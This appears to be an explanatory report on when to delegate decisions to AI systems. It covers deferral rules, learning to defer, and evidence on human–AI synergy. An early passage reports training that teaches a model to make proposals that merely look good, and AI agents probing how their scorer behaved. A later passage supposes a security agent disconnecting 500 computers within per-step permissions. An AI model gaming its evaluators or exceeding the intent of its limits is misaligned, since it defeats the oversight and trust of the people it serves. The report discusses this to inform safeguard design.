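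In *Tying the Politicians' Hands*, Laussel and Long (2019) study a principal who knows neither the size nor the direction of an agent's bias. They find that she should set a floor as well as a cap on the agent's decisions, and that she should narrow the permitted range as her uncertainty about the bias grows. Their result applies when she is even less certain about the world than about the agent, and when the bias is zero on average. Neither condition is guaranteed with a learned system, but the general advice seems right.

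Limits become more valuable when errors are rare and large. In the flood example, an agent that is exactly right in 999 decisions out of 1,000 and off by 10 in the other has an expected loss of 0.1, which is worse than never consulting it. If the agent can't spend less than 0 or more than 1, the expected loss is at most 0.001. The principal can set those bounds without knowing the agent's goals or why it fails.

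The economists also assume that the agent anticipates the principal's response, which is too pessimistic for many machines. A fixed classifier whose scores are always 0.2 too high will not raise them further when the bank starts subtracting 0.2, so the bank can correct the error completely and the strategic problem of the advice game does not arise. But if developers keep retraining a model on which proposals people approve, training may teach it to make proposals that look good, as it taught the robot hand to appear to hold an object. The AI agents in the Hugging Face incident also spent a lot of effort working out how their scorer behaved. Dessein's warning about vetoes may well apply to systems like these.

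Herrmann and colleagues assume that the agent maximises expected utility, meaning that it has consistent preferences and chooses whatever it expects to satisfy them best. They concede that this assumption rarely holds in practice, and that AI systems based on neural networks may have circular preferences or behave differently in different contexts. They argue that if delegating everything requires near-perfect alignment even from a consistent agent, an opaque and inconsistent agent can only make the problem harder. This is plausible, although they do not prove it. Inconsistency is a bigger problem for the numerical comparisons, because a bias measured in one context may not exist in another.

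The score also requires knowing the distribution of problems that the principal faces and the distribution that the agent faces. Principals rarely know the agent's distribution, because an AI agent's own actions help determine which problems it faces next.

A principal could learn from experience instead. Herrmann and colleagues treat each choice between delegating and deciding alone as a pull on one of two slot machines with unknown odds, and use a standard algorithm that tries both and gradually favours the better one. In their simulations, it always settled on the right choice when the payoffs varied little. They accept that trial and error is less useful as the stakes rise. Rare disasters also make payoffs vary a lot. A principal who watched the agent with the one-in-a-thousand failure make 1,000 decisions would have a 37% chance of seeing no failure.

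These objections weaken the exact figures more than they weaken the case for context-specific delegation. Such delegation requires evidence about one kind of decision, gathered under conditions like those in which the agent will work, and a comparison with what the principal would otherwise have done. New evidence is needed when what the agent can do changes. If the bank lets its fraud software freeze whole accounts as well as decline single payments, the software's beliefs and aims may be unchanged, but its record on payments is little guide to the harm of wrongly freezing someone's salary.

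## Which decisions suit a machine, and which cases should return to a person?

Even with good evidence about its fraud software, a bank must choose which kinds of decision to hand over, such as declining card payments or freezing accounts. That choice depends on factors such as whether anyone can undo a mistake. Within each kind, the bank must also choose which cases the software should pass to an analyst, a step known as deferral. This depends on whether the software or the analyst is more likely to judge a particular case correctly.

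### Features of the decision

Tomašev and colleagues list 11 characteristics of a task that affect how to delegate it. Several, such as running costs and computing resources, mainly concern efficiency. The most important here are criticality (how bad a failure would be), reversibility, verifiability (how easily the result can be checked), contextuality (how much outside information the task needs, and how sensitive that information is) and subjectivity (how far success is a matter of preference).

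The harm an error does depends heavily on whether someone can undo it. Suppose software that deletes old databases picks the wrong one once in 1,000 deletions, and each mistake costs the firm £1 million. The expected loss is £1,000 per deletion. Having an engineer check each deletion costs £20 and catches nine mistakes in ten, which cuts the expected loss by £900. Now suppose the firm keeps a copy of everything for 30 days, always notices a mistake within that time and can restore the data for £2,000. The expected loss without the check falls to £2 per deletion, so the £20 check costs more than it saves. These figures are invented, but they show that a principal can sometimes make a decision safe to delegate without improving the machine.

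Tomašev and colleagues propose that a principal delegate a task only if someone can check the outcome precisely, and otherwise keep splitting it until each part meets that test. The rule suits mathematical proofs and computer code with automatic tests. It seems too strict as a general rule, because open-ended research does badly by it and a firm that followed it would struggle to delegate research to its own staff. But splitting a task often helps. Software could list the databases that nobody has opened for a year, copy them, test the copies and take the originals offline for a month, leaving an engineer to approve only the final deletion.

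Their list omits the speed of feedback, which determines how many mistakes accumulate before anyone notices. If a system makes 10,000 decisions a day and its error rate rises from 1% to 5%, it makes 400 extra mistakes a day. A principal who finds out after one day has 400 extra mistakes to correct, compared with 36,000 after 90 days.

A short deadline, by contrast, is a reason to delegate even to a mediocre machine, because the alternative may be no decision at all. But some deadlines are design choices. A bank can't make a shopper wait an hour at the till, but it can hold a large transfer for an hour while an analyst reviews it.

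Context matters because software can use only what someone has recorded and given to it. Supplying more context can help, but Tomašev and colleagues point out that it also exposes more private data. When a decision depends on preference, such as which logo is attractive, there is no set of right answers against which to measure a machine's error rate. The machine can still draw 20 logos for a person to choose from, because rejecting them all takes only a minute.

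### A payment, a loan and a database

| | Blocking a payment | Refusing a loan | Deleting a database |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of an error | Usually a lost sale and an annoyed customer | Possibly a lost home or business | Anything up to the whole firm |
| Can someone undo it? | Usually, once the customer confirms the payment | Partly, if the applicant appeals in time | Only with a working copy |
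| Can someone check it? | Yes, by asking the customer | Hardly ever | Yes, but the check must come first |
| Feedback | Minutes for a wrong block, weeks for a missed fraud | Usually none | At once, or when someone next needs the data |
| Time available | Milliseconds | Hours to weeks | Usually days |
| Need for context | Low | High | High |
| Matter of preference? | Only in how many false alarms to accept | Partly, in what risks to take and what counts as fair | Hardly |

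Blocking a payment suits a machine on nearly every row of the table. Deleting a database seems unsuitable on most rows, but the features that make it least suitable are the easiest to change, as the 30-day copy shows.

The loan is the most awkward of the three because the lender sees whether its borrowers repay, but not whether the people it refused would have done so. Software that wrongly refused every self-employed plumber could run for years without making a visible mistake. The lender can get some evidence by granting a small random sample of the loans the software would refuse, but it will lose money on some of them.

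Unlike a wrong refusal, a wrong loan approval shows up in missed payments, and much of the cost falls on the lender that chose the software. A lender might therefore sensibly let the machine approve loans by itself and send proposed refusals to a person. This wouldn't satisfy those who think a machine shouldn't judge people at all, whose objection is more about who answers for the decision than about its accuracy.

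### What people want to hand over

For *Ask not what AI can do, but what AI should do*, Lubars and Tan (2019) asked people in the United States how much of a task they would give to AI. They collected 992 usable answers about 100 tasks through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs. Each respondent rated one task for difficulty, risk and trust in the machine, then chose a level from 1 (no AI) to 4 (full automation). Half imagined doing the task themselves and also rated their motivation, while the other half imagined asking someone else to do it.

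None of the 100 tasks averaged 3.5 or more, the threshold the researchers set for an overall preference for full automation. The most common choice was level 2, where the person leads and the AI helps. Scheduling an important business meeting averaged 3.0, diagnosing flu 2.4, and jury service and explaining a cancer diagnosis 1.4 each.

Willingness to delegate correlated most strongly with trust in the machine's ability, at 0.52 for people's own tasks and 0.59 for other people's. People were less willing to delegate tasks that needed social skills or creativity. The perceived impact of a failure was only weakly linked to willingness to delegate, and the link was not statistically significant after Lubars and Tan corrected for the number of comparisons. Whether people wanted an explanation from the machine had no clear link either.

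This survey is a poor guide to what a principal ought to delegate. Each version collected only four or five answers per task, and people who rated the same task agreed little more than chance would predict. Their views also depended mostly on how capable they thought AI was, and AI has changed a great deal since 2019. The weak influence of risk on their answers is a more lasting warning, because people who come to trust a machine's ability may hand over a decision without thinking much about what happens when it fails.

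### Chow's rule

Even when a kind of decision suits a machine, some cases will be too uncertain for it to decide. The classic rule for handling these cases comes from pattern recognition. *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* credits a 1970 paper by Chow with the idea of weighing the penalty for abstaining.

Suppose a wrong answer costs *L* and passing the case to a person costs *c*. If the machine's best answer has probability *p* of being right, using it costs (1 − *p*) × *L* on average. The machine should pass the case on when this is more than *c*, which means when *p* is below 1 − *c*/*L*. If a review costs £5 and a mistake costs £50, the machine should decide only when its answer is at least 90% likely to be right. For a £5,000 mistake the threshold is 99.9%, and for a £5 million mistake it is 99.9999%.

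Nobody is likely to know whether 99.9999% confidence in a machine is justified. To be 95% sure that it makes fewer than one mistake in a million, a tester would need about 3 million similar cases without an error. When a mistake would be harmful enough to require this much confidence, the principal should ignore the confidence score and either keep the decision or find a way to make it reversible. It therefore makes sense to sort decisions by kind before sorting individual cases.

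When the two mistakes have different costs, the machine needs two thresholds. The bank described earlier loses £100 when it misses a fraud and £10 when it blocks an honest customer. Suppose a review costs £2 and always gives the right answer. If the chance of fraud is *q*, approving the payment costs 100*q* on average and blocking it costs 10(1 − *q*). Approval is cheapest when *q* is below 2%, and blocking is cheapest when *q* is above 80%. The software should send everything in between to an analyst. That includes a payment with a 3% chance of fraud, even though it is almost certainly honest.

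### Learning to defer

Chow's rule applies the same penalty to every referral, as if the reviewer were equally good at every case. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) drops that assumption and calls the result learning to defer. It gives the example of a model that looks for melanoma and is bad at detecting the kind without pigment. Under Chow's rule, the model would refer those cases to a doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at them, the model should decide despite its low confidence. Conversely, it should refer a case even when its confidence is fairly high if the doctor knows that illness very well.

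Let *M*(*x*) be the expected cost if the machine decides case *x*, and *H*(*x*) the expected cost if a person does, including the person's time. The rule is to defer when *H*(*x*) is less than *M*(*x*). Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, write the decision to defer as a function *r*(*x*), which is 1 if the case goes to the person and 0 if the machine keeps it. In this notation, the expected cost of the whole system is

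E[(1 − *r*(*x*)) × *M*(*x*) + *r*(*x*) × *H*(*x*)].

If all mistakes are equally serious and review uses no time or money, each case should go to whichever is more likely to be right, the machine or its reviewer. A machine with a 60% chance of being right should keep a case that its reviewer would get right 55% of the time, but a machine with a 95% chance should hand over a case that its reviewer would get right 99% of the time.

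One way to apply this is to train the machine as usual, train a second model to predict when the reviewer will be right, and compare the two. Mozannar and Sontag argue that it is often better to train the machine and the deferral rule together, because the machine can then concentrate on the cases the reviewer finds hard. In one of their examples, the reviewer is perfect on a large group of cases and poor on a small one. A simple model trained on all the cases does badly on both groups, while one fitted only to the small group can do well on it. In 200 simulated trials of this kind, their method beat separate training by an average of 6.4 percentage points. On a standard set of small photographs, with only 2,000 to train on, it reached 70.1% accuracy against 62.3%.

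The reviewers in these tests were simulated, which made them unusually regular. Deferral also affected fairness in a way that testing the classifier and the reviewer separately would not have shown. In a test on spotting offensive tweets, the classifier's rate of wrongly flagging tweets was 22.6 percentage points higher for tweets in African-American English than for other tweets. For the simulated reviewer, the gap was only 3 points. When the obvious method divided the tweets between them, the gap for the whole system rose to 44.9 points. With another simulated reviewer, who made more mistakes on the other tweets, it fell to 15.1 points. A principal who cares about fairness therefore has to measure it on the system's final decisions.

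### Ten thousand cases a day

In an example with invented numbers, a system handles 10,000 cases a day and groups them by its own confidence. People make mistakes in 10% of the cases in each group.

| Machine's confidence | Cases | Errors if the machine decides | Errors if people decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 8,000 | 80 (1%) | 800 |
| Middling | 1,500 | 120 (8%) | 150 |
| Low | 500 | 200 (40%) | 50 |
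| All | 10,000 | 400 | 1,000 |

The machine alone makes 400 errors, and people alone make 1,000. If the machine keeps the high and middling cases and passes the other 500 to people, the total falls to 250: 80 in the high cases, 120 in the middling cases and 50 in the cases people decide. Although people are much worse than the machine overall, this division removes more than a third of the machine's errors because people handle only the cases where it does worst.

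The machine's 8% error rate on the middling cases is a reason to defer them to a reviewer only if the reviewer's error rate is lower. Here, having people check those cases too would raise the total to 80 + 150 + 50, or 280 mistakes. The manager would pay for 1,500 more reviews a day and get 30 more mistakes.

### When deferral stops helping

Passing cases to people reduces errors only if the machine's confidence scores identify the doubtful ones. If the scores were meaningless, the 500 cases passed on would be a random sample. The machine would have got only 20 of them wrong, while people would get 50 wrong, so total errors would rise from 400 to 430. A less extreme failure is more likely. If the machine gave high confidence scores to half of the 500 hard cases, it would pass on only the other 250, and total errors would be 325.

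Some calibration problems are easy to fix. If a machine reports 99% confidence for answers that are right 92% of the time, staff can compare its past scores with the results and adjust the threshold for referring cases to a person. If it is overconfident about only one kind of answer, a single threshold no longer works well. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule, which uses a single threshold, is not the best rule when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each category. But no threshold will catch the mistakes a machine makes with high confidence, as learned systems often do on unfamiliar cases.

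Finding such cases means checking some that the machine didn't pass on, which is hard because reviewers also make mistakes. Suppose reviewers look at a random 80 of the 8,000 high-confidence cases each day, and every case has a yes-or-no answer. If their mistakes are independent of the machine's, they will disagree with it about nine times, and the machine will be wrong in fewer than one of these. The principal therefore needs a better test, such as several reviewers per case or, for payments, what the customer later reports.

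Deferral also fails when people find the same cases hard. Suppose people get 45% of the machine's 500 doubtful cases wrong. Their error rate over all 10,000 cases could still be 10% if they got about 8% of the others wrong. Passing on the doubtful cases would now produce 225 errors instead of 200, for a total of 425. The principal therefore needs to know how reviewers do on the kind of case the machine sends them, not just their average. If both the machine and the reviewers do badly on those cases, it may be best to get more information. In the melanoma example, the doctor can order extra tests, which may be more useful than a second opinion on the same photograph.

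Finally, there may be too few reviewers for all the doubtful cases. In the original example, having a person take a doubtful case prevents 0.3 errors on average, so a team with time for only 200 of them would bring the total down to 340. The team should start with the cases where a person would make the most difference, which may not be the ones where the machine is most likely to be wrong. A review lowers the chance of error by only 5 percentage points if the machine has a 40% chance of being wrong and the reviewer 35%, but by 18 points if those chances are 20% and 2%.

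A fixed threshold also doesn't limit how many cases reach the reviewers. If a wave of fraud produced 3,000 doubtful cases in a day and the team could handle 500, the bank would have to delay the other 2,500, block them or let the machine decide. It should choose beforehand, because tired reviewers who rush through the queue may do no better than the machine. Mozannar and Sontag describe a related approach, selective classification, which limits the share of cases the machine may pass on instead of setting a penalty for each.

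### Who should choose the cases?

So far the machine has chosen which cases to pass to a person. In many offices, staff choose instead, asking an AI system for help when they think they need it. *Cognitive Challenges in Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration* (Fügener, Grahl and colleagues, 2022) compared the two arrangements and found that only the machine chose well which cases to hand over.

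*Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration* (2019), an earlier working paper, describes the experiments in detail. People recruited online labelled 100 photographs of animals and everyday objects, choosing from ten possible answers for each. The AI was an image classifier from Google. Some people worked alone. Others knew how accurate the AI was and could hand it any photograph after looking at it. When the AI decided which photographs to delegate, it handed to a person every one for which its confidence was below 71.7%, the average accuracy of people working alone.

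| Arrangement | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| People alone | 71.7% |
| People choose what to give the AI | 74.0% |
| AI alone | 77.0% |
| AI chooses what to give people | 87.0% |
| Perfect choice for every photograph | 89.9% |

People who could hand photographs to the AI did slightly better than people working alone, but the difference was not statistically significant. They would have done better by handing over every photograph. When the AI passed work to people instead, it gained ten percentage points, even though those people were less accurate than it was. Only three of the 146 people in that group left it worse off than working alone.

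The reason was not dislike of machines. In a second experiment with 453 people, Fügener and colleagues explained to one group that it was best to keep a photograph only when certain of the answer, and applied this rule automatically for another group. Accuracy was 1.9 points higher in the first group and 2.7 points higher in the second than in a group with no such help, but only the larger gain was statistically significant. Neither group clearly beat the AI alone.

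People had only limited knowledge of their own ability. In the group without help, they were right about the photographs they kept 43% of the time when least certain and 87% when most certain, so they were still wrong on about one in eight of their surest answers. In the first experiment, among photographs that were harder than average, difficulty had no effect on how often people handed them over.

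The AI had some advantages that it might not have in real use. The photographs were of the kind it had trained on, and its confidence was almost perfectly calibrated, averaging 76.9% when it was right 77% of the time. People in that group also labelled all 100 photographs, and the researchers afterwards counted their answers only where the AI would have deferred. Real reviewers would see only hard cases, and might do worse by the end of the day.

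Even so, the gap is large enough to suggest that a well-tested machine should do the first sort. It should rate its reviewers using records of their past decisions, because their own sense of what they are good at is unreliable. People still need a way to take over a case the machine has kept. For example, a bank employee may know that a customer has just died when the software has no record of it.

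### Deferral with language models

Researchers have begun to apply these methods to language models. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) describes how learning to defer has expanded from one reviewer to several, so a system can also choose whom to ask. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) cites work on dividing up questions in text-based question answering with language models, and on controlling each reviewer's workload. Calibration remains difficult because current models tend to be overconfident even when they are wrong, as Tomašev and colleagues note.

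Deciding which cases to return to a person is even harder with AI agents, because a job has many steps and it isn't obvious what counts as a case. An agent that is 99% sure of each step will complete 20 steps without a mistake only about 82% of the time, if its mistakes are independent. It could stay above a 95% confidence threshold at every step and still fail nearly one job in five.

An agent can also have the right answer but no authority to act on it. In *Toward a Science of Intent*, Armesto and Kolb (2026) propose that a principal define a region of permitted actions in advance, called a delegation envelope. The agent acts freely inside it, asks at the boundary, and outside it either refers the matter to someone with authority or does nothing. In their example, an agent that rebooks business trips may hold a domestic fare in the same cabin if it costs at most $200 more, but it must ask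 before changing an international trip. The more serious the action, the more confident the agent must be that the action is permitted. This resembles Chow's rule, but it covers doubt about permission as well as accuracy. Armesto and Kolb have not yet tested the framework.

They also point out that steps that are acceptable individually can be unacceptable together. A company may let someone draft a payment or approve one, but not do both for the same payment. The same problem arises when an agent repeats a harmless step. Their security agent may disconnect an infected computer but not delete its data, which seems a sensible limit because staff can reconnect a computer in minutes. But without a limit on the total, the agent could shut down the company by disconnecting 500 computers in an hour, even though each disconnection was allowed.

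## Does a person with a machine decide better than either alone?

Deferral gives each case to either the machine or a person. Many organisations instead use both for every case, and a person decides after seeing the machine's recommendation. A hospital that shows its doctors a program's diagnosis hopes that doctor and program together will catch mistakes that either would make alone.

People often confuse two claims. One is that a person decides better with a machine than without it. The other is that the pair decides better than either would alone, which researchers call human–AI synergy. Suppose people working alone get 60% of cases right, the machine alone gets 80% and the pair gets 75%. The machine has improved people's accuracy by 15 percentage points, but there is no synergy, and the organisation would make fewer mistakes if it used the machine alone.

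### What 106 experiments found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, the machine alone and the two together.

To compare such different tests, they expressed each result as Hedges' *g*, an effect size equal to the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation. The standard deviation measures how widely individual scores spread around the average. If it is 10 points on some test, an effect of −0.23 means the pair scored an average of 2.3 points lower than whatever it was compared with.

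| Comparison | Average effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Pair against people alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Pair against the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, in decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The same, in creation tasks | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The same, where people were stronger alone | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the machine was stronger alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

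On average, people did better with a machine's help than alone, but the stronger of the two working alone did better still. This comparison is slightly unfair to the pair, because when person and machine are about equally good, whichever scores higher in an experiment does so partly by luck. Luck can't explain why the last two rows differ so much.

The results also vary widely around the average. Vaccaro and colleagues estimate that about 98% of the variation in the synergy results reflects something other than sampling error, so the average of −0.23 is a poor prediction for any particular office or hospital. It is more useful as evidence that adding a person does not always improve decisions.

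### Fake reviews and birds

One of the pooled experiments shows how the same arrangement can succeed or fail. People saw an item with an AI system's answer, and sometimes a description of how accurate the system was on items of that type. The researchers kept the interface, the participant pool and the system's accuracy the same across several tasks.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
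|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Both tasks probably left room for synergy. If people and the machine made mistakes independently, which is assumed here only for convenience, at least one of them would be right on 88% of the reviews and 95% of the birds. The result then depends on whom people believe when only one is right. If people also never changed an answer that both had right or corrected one that both had wrong, they chose correctly in about 60% of those cases for the reviews, whereas always siding with the machine would have been correct in 69%. For the birds, they chose correctly in about 86%, compared with 61% if they had always trusted themselves.

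Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to rely on the machine. This hypothesis fits the table of averages. In more than 95% of the systems they studied, a person had the final say, so where the machine was stronger, the weaker party was usually deciding whose answer to use. In the photograph experiment by Fügener and colleagues, the stronger party made that choice, and the combination beat the machine alone.

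### Why creation tasks differ from decision tasks

In a decision task, people choose from a fixed set of options, such as whether a review is real or fake. In a creation task, they produce something open-ended, such as a summary or an image. The positive average for creation tasks is based on only 34 results and could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task is statistically significant.

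A likely reason is that people and machines divide the two kinds of work differently. In most of the decision experiments, the machine and the person each produced a complete answer and the person then picked one, so much of the work was duplicated. Someone who writes a report with a language model can supply the idea and the facts that the model lacks and leave the routine paragraphs to it.

A decision can also be divided between a person and a machine. A lender's software could work out whether an applicant can afford the repayments, while an employee phones to ask about a gap in the applicant's earnings. Only three of the 106 experiments assigned separate parts of the task to people and the machine in advance. Their average effect was +0.22, with an interval from −0.42 to +0.87, which is too wide to show whether dividing the work helps or hurts.

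### Explanations and feedback

In the 2024 meta-analysis, neither explanations nor statements of confidence from the machine made a significant difference to synergy, although explanations are an obvious remedy for misplaced trust.

In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2026), Berger, Burton and colleagues reply that most of these experiments gave people no chance to learn. They reviewed all 74 studies behind the 106 experiments. In the typical study, people judged about 30 items in a single session, without practice, and never found out which answers were right. Only 10 studies gave feedback on outcomes in any condition.

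An explanation is hard to use without feedback. If a program marks a review as fake and lists its many superlatives as the reason, a reader can't tell whether that is a good reason until she has seen whether such reviews turn out to be fake. The pooled results fit this account. Explanations without feedback were associated with clearly negative synergy, at −0.31 (interval −0.48 to −0.11). Explanations with feedback were associated with a tentatively positive effect of 0.30, although the interval, from −0.18 to 0.48, includes zero. In studies without explanations, feedback made no clear difference.

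This evidence is correlational. None of the 74 studies gave feedback to some participants but not others, so the studies with feedback may have done better for some other reason. Only 24 results combined feedback with explanations. The direction of the effect stayed the same when Berger and colleagues controlled for each of the other study features in the original meta-analysis, one at a time. They call for experiments that vary feedback directly, which seems right because the result is promising but the data are limited.

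Someone who learns from good feedback that the machine is usually right will copy it more often, which brings the pair up to the machine's level and no further. To do better than the machine, the person has to learn which of its answers to reject. In three studies with detailed enough records, Berger and colleagues found that people came to rely more on a better-performing AI over time when they had informative signals. Many real decisions, such as refusing a loan, don't provide such signals.

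A later experiment shows how hard it is to tell which AI answers to reject. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested advice from an AI system that was right 75% of the time. When participants saw only the system's overall advice, they relied on it appropriately, accepting right answers and overriding wrong ones, in 61.8% of cases. Adding explanations and separate advice for each type of input raised this to 66.9%, still below the 75% they would have scored by accepting every answer. The experiment detected a change only in cases where the AI was right.

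### Newer models

Most of the systems in the 2024 meta-analysis were older than today's language models. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, which produces text, images or other content, using an almost entirely new set of studies. People working with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53 on average across 1,955 results. In the 54 experiments that also tested the AI alone, people working with AI again fell short of whichever did better alone, the person or the AI, by 0.35 (interval 0.18 to 0.52).

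Removing outlying experiments reduces the shortfall to 0.20. AI agents did nearly all the searching, reading and data extraction for this update, and humans checked only 30 papers at each stage. The update also includes only peer-reviewed experiments, which tend to lag behind the latest models.

Among the analysis's secondary findings, experiments that divided the labour between person and machine showed more synergy. Explanations from the machine were associated with larger gains over people alone, as we would expect if explanations mainly persuade people to follow a machine that is better than they are. These findings are only suggestive, because they are also correlations and the analysis did not correct for the number of comparisons.

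Medicine has the most detailed experiments. UVA Health's *Does AI Improve Doctors' Diagnoses?* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors used either ChatGPT Plus or ordinary references. The median diagnostic score was 76.3% for doctors using ChatGPT Plus and 73.7% for those using ordinary references. The chatbot alone scored more than 92%.

Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *RareLens*, found a similar pattern with an AI system they built for rare diseases, which combines the answers of several language models. They tested it alongside 23 doctors on the records of 371 patients with rare diseases and 916 without. The system got every step right, from suspecting a rare disease to predicting the outcome, in 21.3% of the rare cases, compared with 10.0% for doctors with its help and 0.8% for doctors alone.

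At the first step, doctors with the system's advice did worse than the system alone. The system recognised 78% of the rare cases, and unaided doctors recognised 37%. With the advice, doctors recognised 57%, which closed about half of the gap. At this step, the advice led them to correct 49.8% of their wrong answers and to abandon only 7.3% of their right ones.

The doctors had to commit to an answer before they saw the system's, which may have made them reluctant to change their own. *Human-AI teaming in healthcare*, a review of 52 clinical studies, found that clinicians gained more when they saw the AI's output alongside the case than when they judged the case first. It also found that junior clinicians gained more than senior ones and that clinician-AI pairs rarely achieved full synergy.

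Adding a doctor does not always make the machine's decisions worse. *Chatbots outperform doctors in diagnosing many diseases, study finds* (Cohen) reports a trial of difficult treatment decisions in which 46 doctors with a chatbot matched the chatbot alone, and both beat 46 doctors without one. A hospital that has to keep a doctor in charge would therefore benefit from the chatbot, but the doctors added nothing measurable to the chatbot's score. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) pooled trials of clinicians working with language models and likewise found that these teams did not consistently outperform the AI alone.

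A high score for the machine alone can also be a poor guide to how it would perform in use. mindbodygreen's *Millions Turn to AI for Health Advice* describes a trial with 1,298 members of the public. Chatbots identified relevant conditions in nearly 95% of cases when researchers gave them the full written scenario, but people who consulted the same kind of chatbot were less likely to identify the condition than people who didn't. Some users left out important details, and others misunderstood the reply. A patient at home can't choose the "AI alone" arrangement, because somebody has to tell the chatbot what is wrong.

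### Once the machine is clearly better

Doctors are now arguing about whether they should stay involved at all. An opinion article in the medical journal *JAMA* claims that a doctor with AI is, or will be, worse than AI alone. Prasad, in *JAMA essay argues that AI will be better than docs*, finds this plausible and notes that the article's authors profit from AI companies, though he thinks such conflicts are common in the journal. *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (Owens, 2026) reports that the American Medical Association insists doctors remain central to patient care.

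The experiments support the article's claim for one common arrangement, in which a person who is worse than the machine at the task sees its answer and can overrule it at will. They don't show that a person who is worse at the task has nothing to contribute.

Suppose a machine's forecasts of monthly sales have a typical error of 10 units and a manager's have a typical error of 20. If their errors are unrelated, a simple average of the two has a typical error of about 11, which is worse than the machine alone. But an average that gives the machine 80% of the weight and the manager 20% has a typical error of about 9, so the less accurate manager still improves the forecast. If the correlation between their errors rises to 0.5, the best weight for the manager falls to zero.

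The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) reports that a weaker forecaster whose errors differ from the group's can add more to the group's forecast than a stronger one that repeats what the group already knows. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) gives an example. On 1,610 questions from a prediction market, where people bet on future events, its AI system did slightly worse than the market, but a combination of the two did better than the market alone.

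Combining a person's judgement with a machine's doesn't always improve on the better of the two. In a tournament on the prospects of new ventures, *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) combined the best human's predictions with those of the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and found that the combination did no better than the model alone. No other pairing of a person and a model helped either. The people and models made their predictions independently, and these were combined afterwards, so the result doesn't show how they would have done working together.

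People can also know or notice something that the machine has missed. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), participants ordered stock after seeing a language model's recommendation, and they improved on it. In one scenario, some orders never arrived. The model did not always detect this and kept following a standard formula, while people wrote off the missing goods and ordered more. A better model might well have detected the problem, so this advantage may not last. People's advantage is more durable when they have information that the machine was not given.

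Average accuracy may be the wrong test. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that it can make sense to include people who lower it, provided they prevent rare and very serious mistakes. A machine might make 20 mistakes in 1,000 decisions, 19 costing £1,000 each and one costing £1 million. A reviewer who always caught the £1 million mistake but introduced 20 new £1,000 ones would raise the number of mistakes from 20 to 39 and cut their total cost from £1,019,000 to £39,000. An experiment that measured only accuracy would show her making the results worse, and one with 30 decisions per person would probably not include the £1 million mistake.

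## How does teamwork change when the machine is a learned system?

Most experiments on joint accuracy give people little chance to learn how the machine behaves. At work, people use the same system for months and learn where it tends to go wrong, much as they would with a colleague. This knowledge is useful only while the system keeps behaving the same way.

The US National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) defines a team as an interdependent group whose members have separate roles and pursue a common goal. Members can have their own aims, provided these don't conflict. They also need to know one another's limits and predict what the others will do. A navigator who knows her pilot starts turns late, for example, will call them out early. Researchers call this common understanding a shared mental model, and studies of human teams link better ones to better performance. *The role of shared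 mental models in human-AI teams* (2022), a review, finds it unclear how the idea applies when some members are machines.

Much of what teamwork requires applied to rule-based machines. A simple autopilot that holds a set altitude has no goals, but its manual describes its purpose, limits and behaviour in each mode. Two copies of the same version behave alike.

With a learned system, training only approximates the designers' goals, and nobody can list all of the system's limits. Retraining can also change how the system behaves while the screen looks the same.

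People also expect teammates to anticipate their needs, which is hard for machines of any kind. The National Academies describe an experiment in which a "synthetic teammate" helped two people control a remotely piloted aircraft. It could communicate in restricted English but did not anticipate what the others needed to know, so they had to ask, which delayed their work on targets. The people then began to behave like the machine, and coordination broke down across the team.

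### Learning when the machine errs

A mental model here is a person's working idea of when the machine errs. *Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) studied how people form one, using a game set on an assembly line. Players had to say whether each object was defective. They could not tell from the object's appearance, but an AI adviser called Marvin suggested an answer. Accepting it earned 4 cents if it was right and cost 16 cents if it was wrong. Pressing "compute" always gave the right answer but earned nothing. Players could therefore make money only by learning when to distrust Marvin.

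For one player, Marvin was wrong about every small circle. After losing money on a small red circle, she began to reject its answers on small red circles, and then lost money on small blue ones. She learned to reject those too. Only after one more mistake on a red one did she work out that colour didn't matter. Most of her mistakes came before round 45.

Players scored higher when a single combination of two features, such as "red and square", described all of Marvin's errors than when two such combinations were needed. Scores generally fell as the number of visible features increased. The researchers discarded the lowest-scoring quarter of players to remove people who weren't trying, which probably makes the learning look easier than it was.

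Real systems rarely have error patterns as simple as failing on every small circle. The person and the machine may also have different information. A doctor may know that a patient skips his medication, while the model has only his records, so failures that follow a pattern in the model's data can look random to her. It can therefore be worth choosing a slightly less accurate model if its users can recognise the cases it gets wrong. Evidence on this is still limited. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) notes that little research has compared different patterns of AI error.

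### When a more accurate model makes the team worse

A second study by the same researchers, *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), examines what happens to a user's mental model of a machine when the machine changes. In its opening example, a doctor uses a model that predicts with 95% accuracy whether patients will return to hospital, and she learns to trust it on elderly patients. The developer then replaces it with a 98% accurate model that makes mistakes on elderly patients.

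Suppose the old model made 50 errors in 1,000 patients, all of them about younger people, whose cases the doctor always checks. The new model makes 20 errors, all about the elderly. If her checks are perfect and she still checks only the younger patients' cases, the number of errors she misses rises from 0 to 20.

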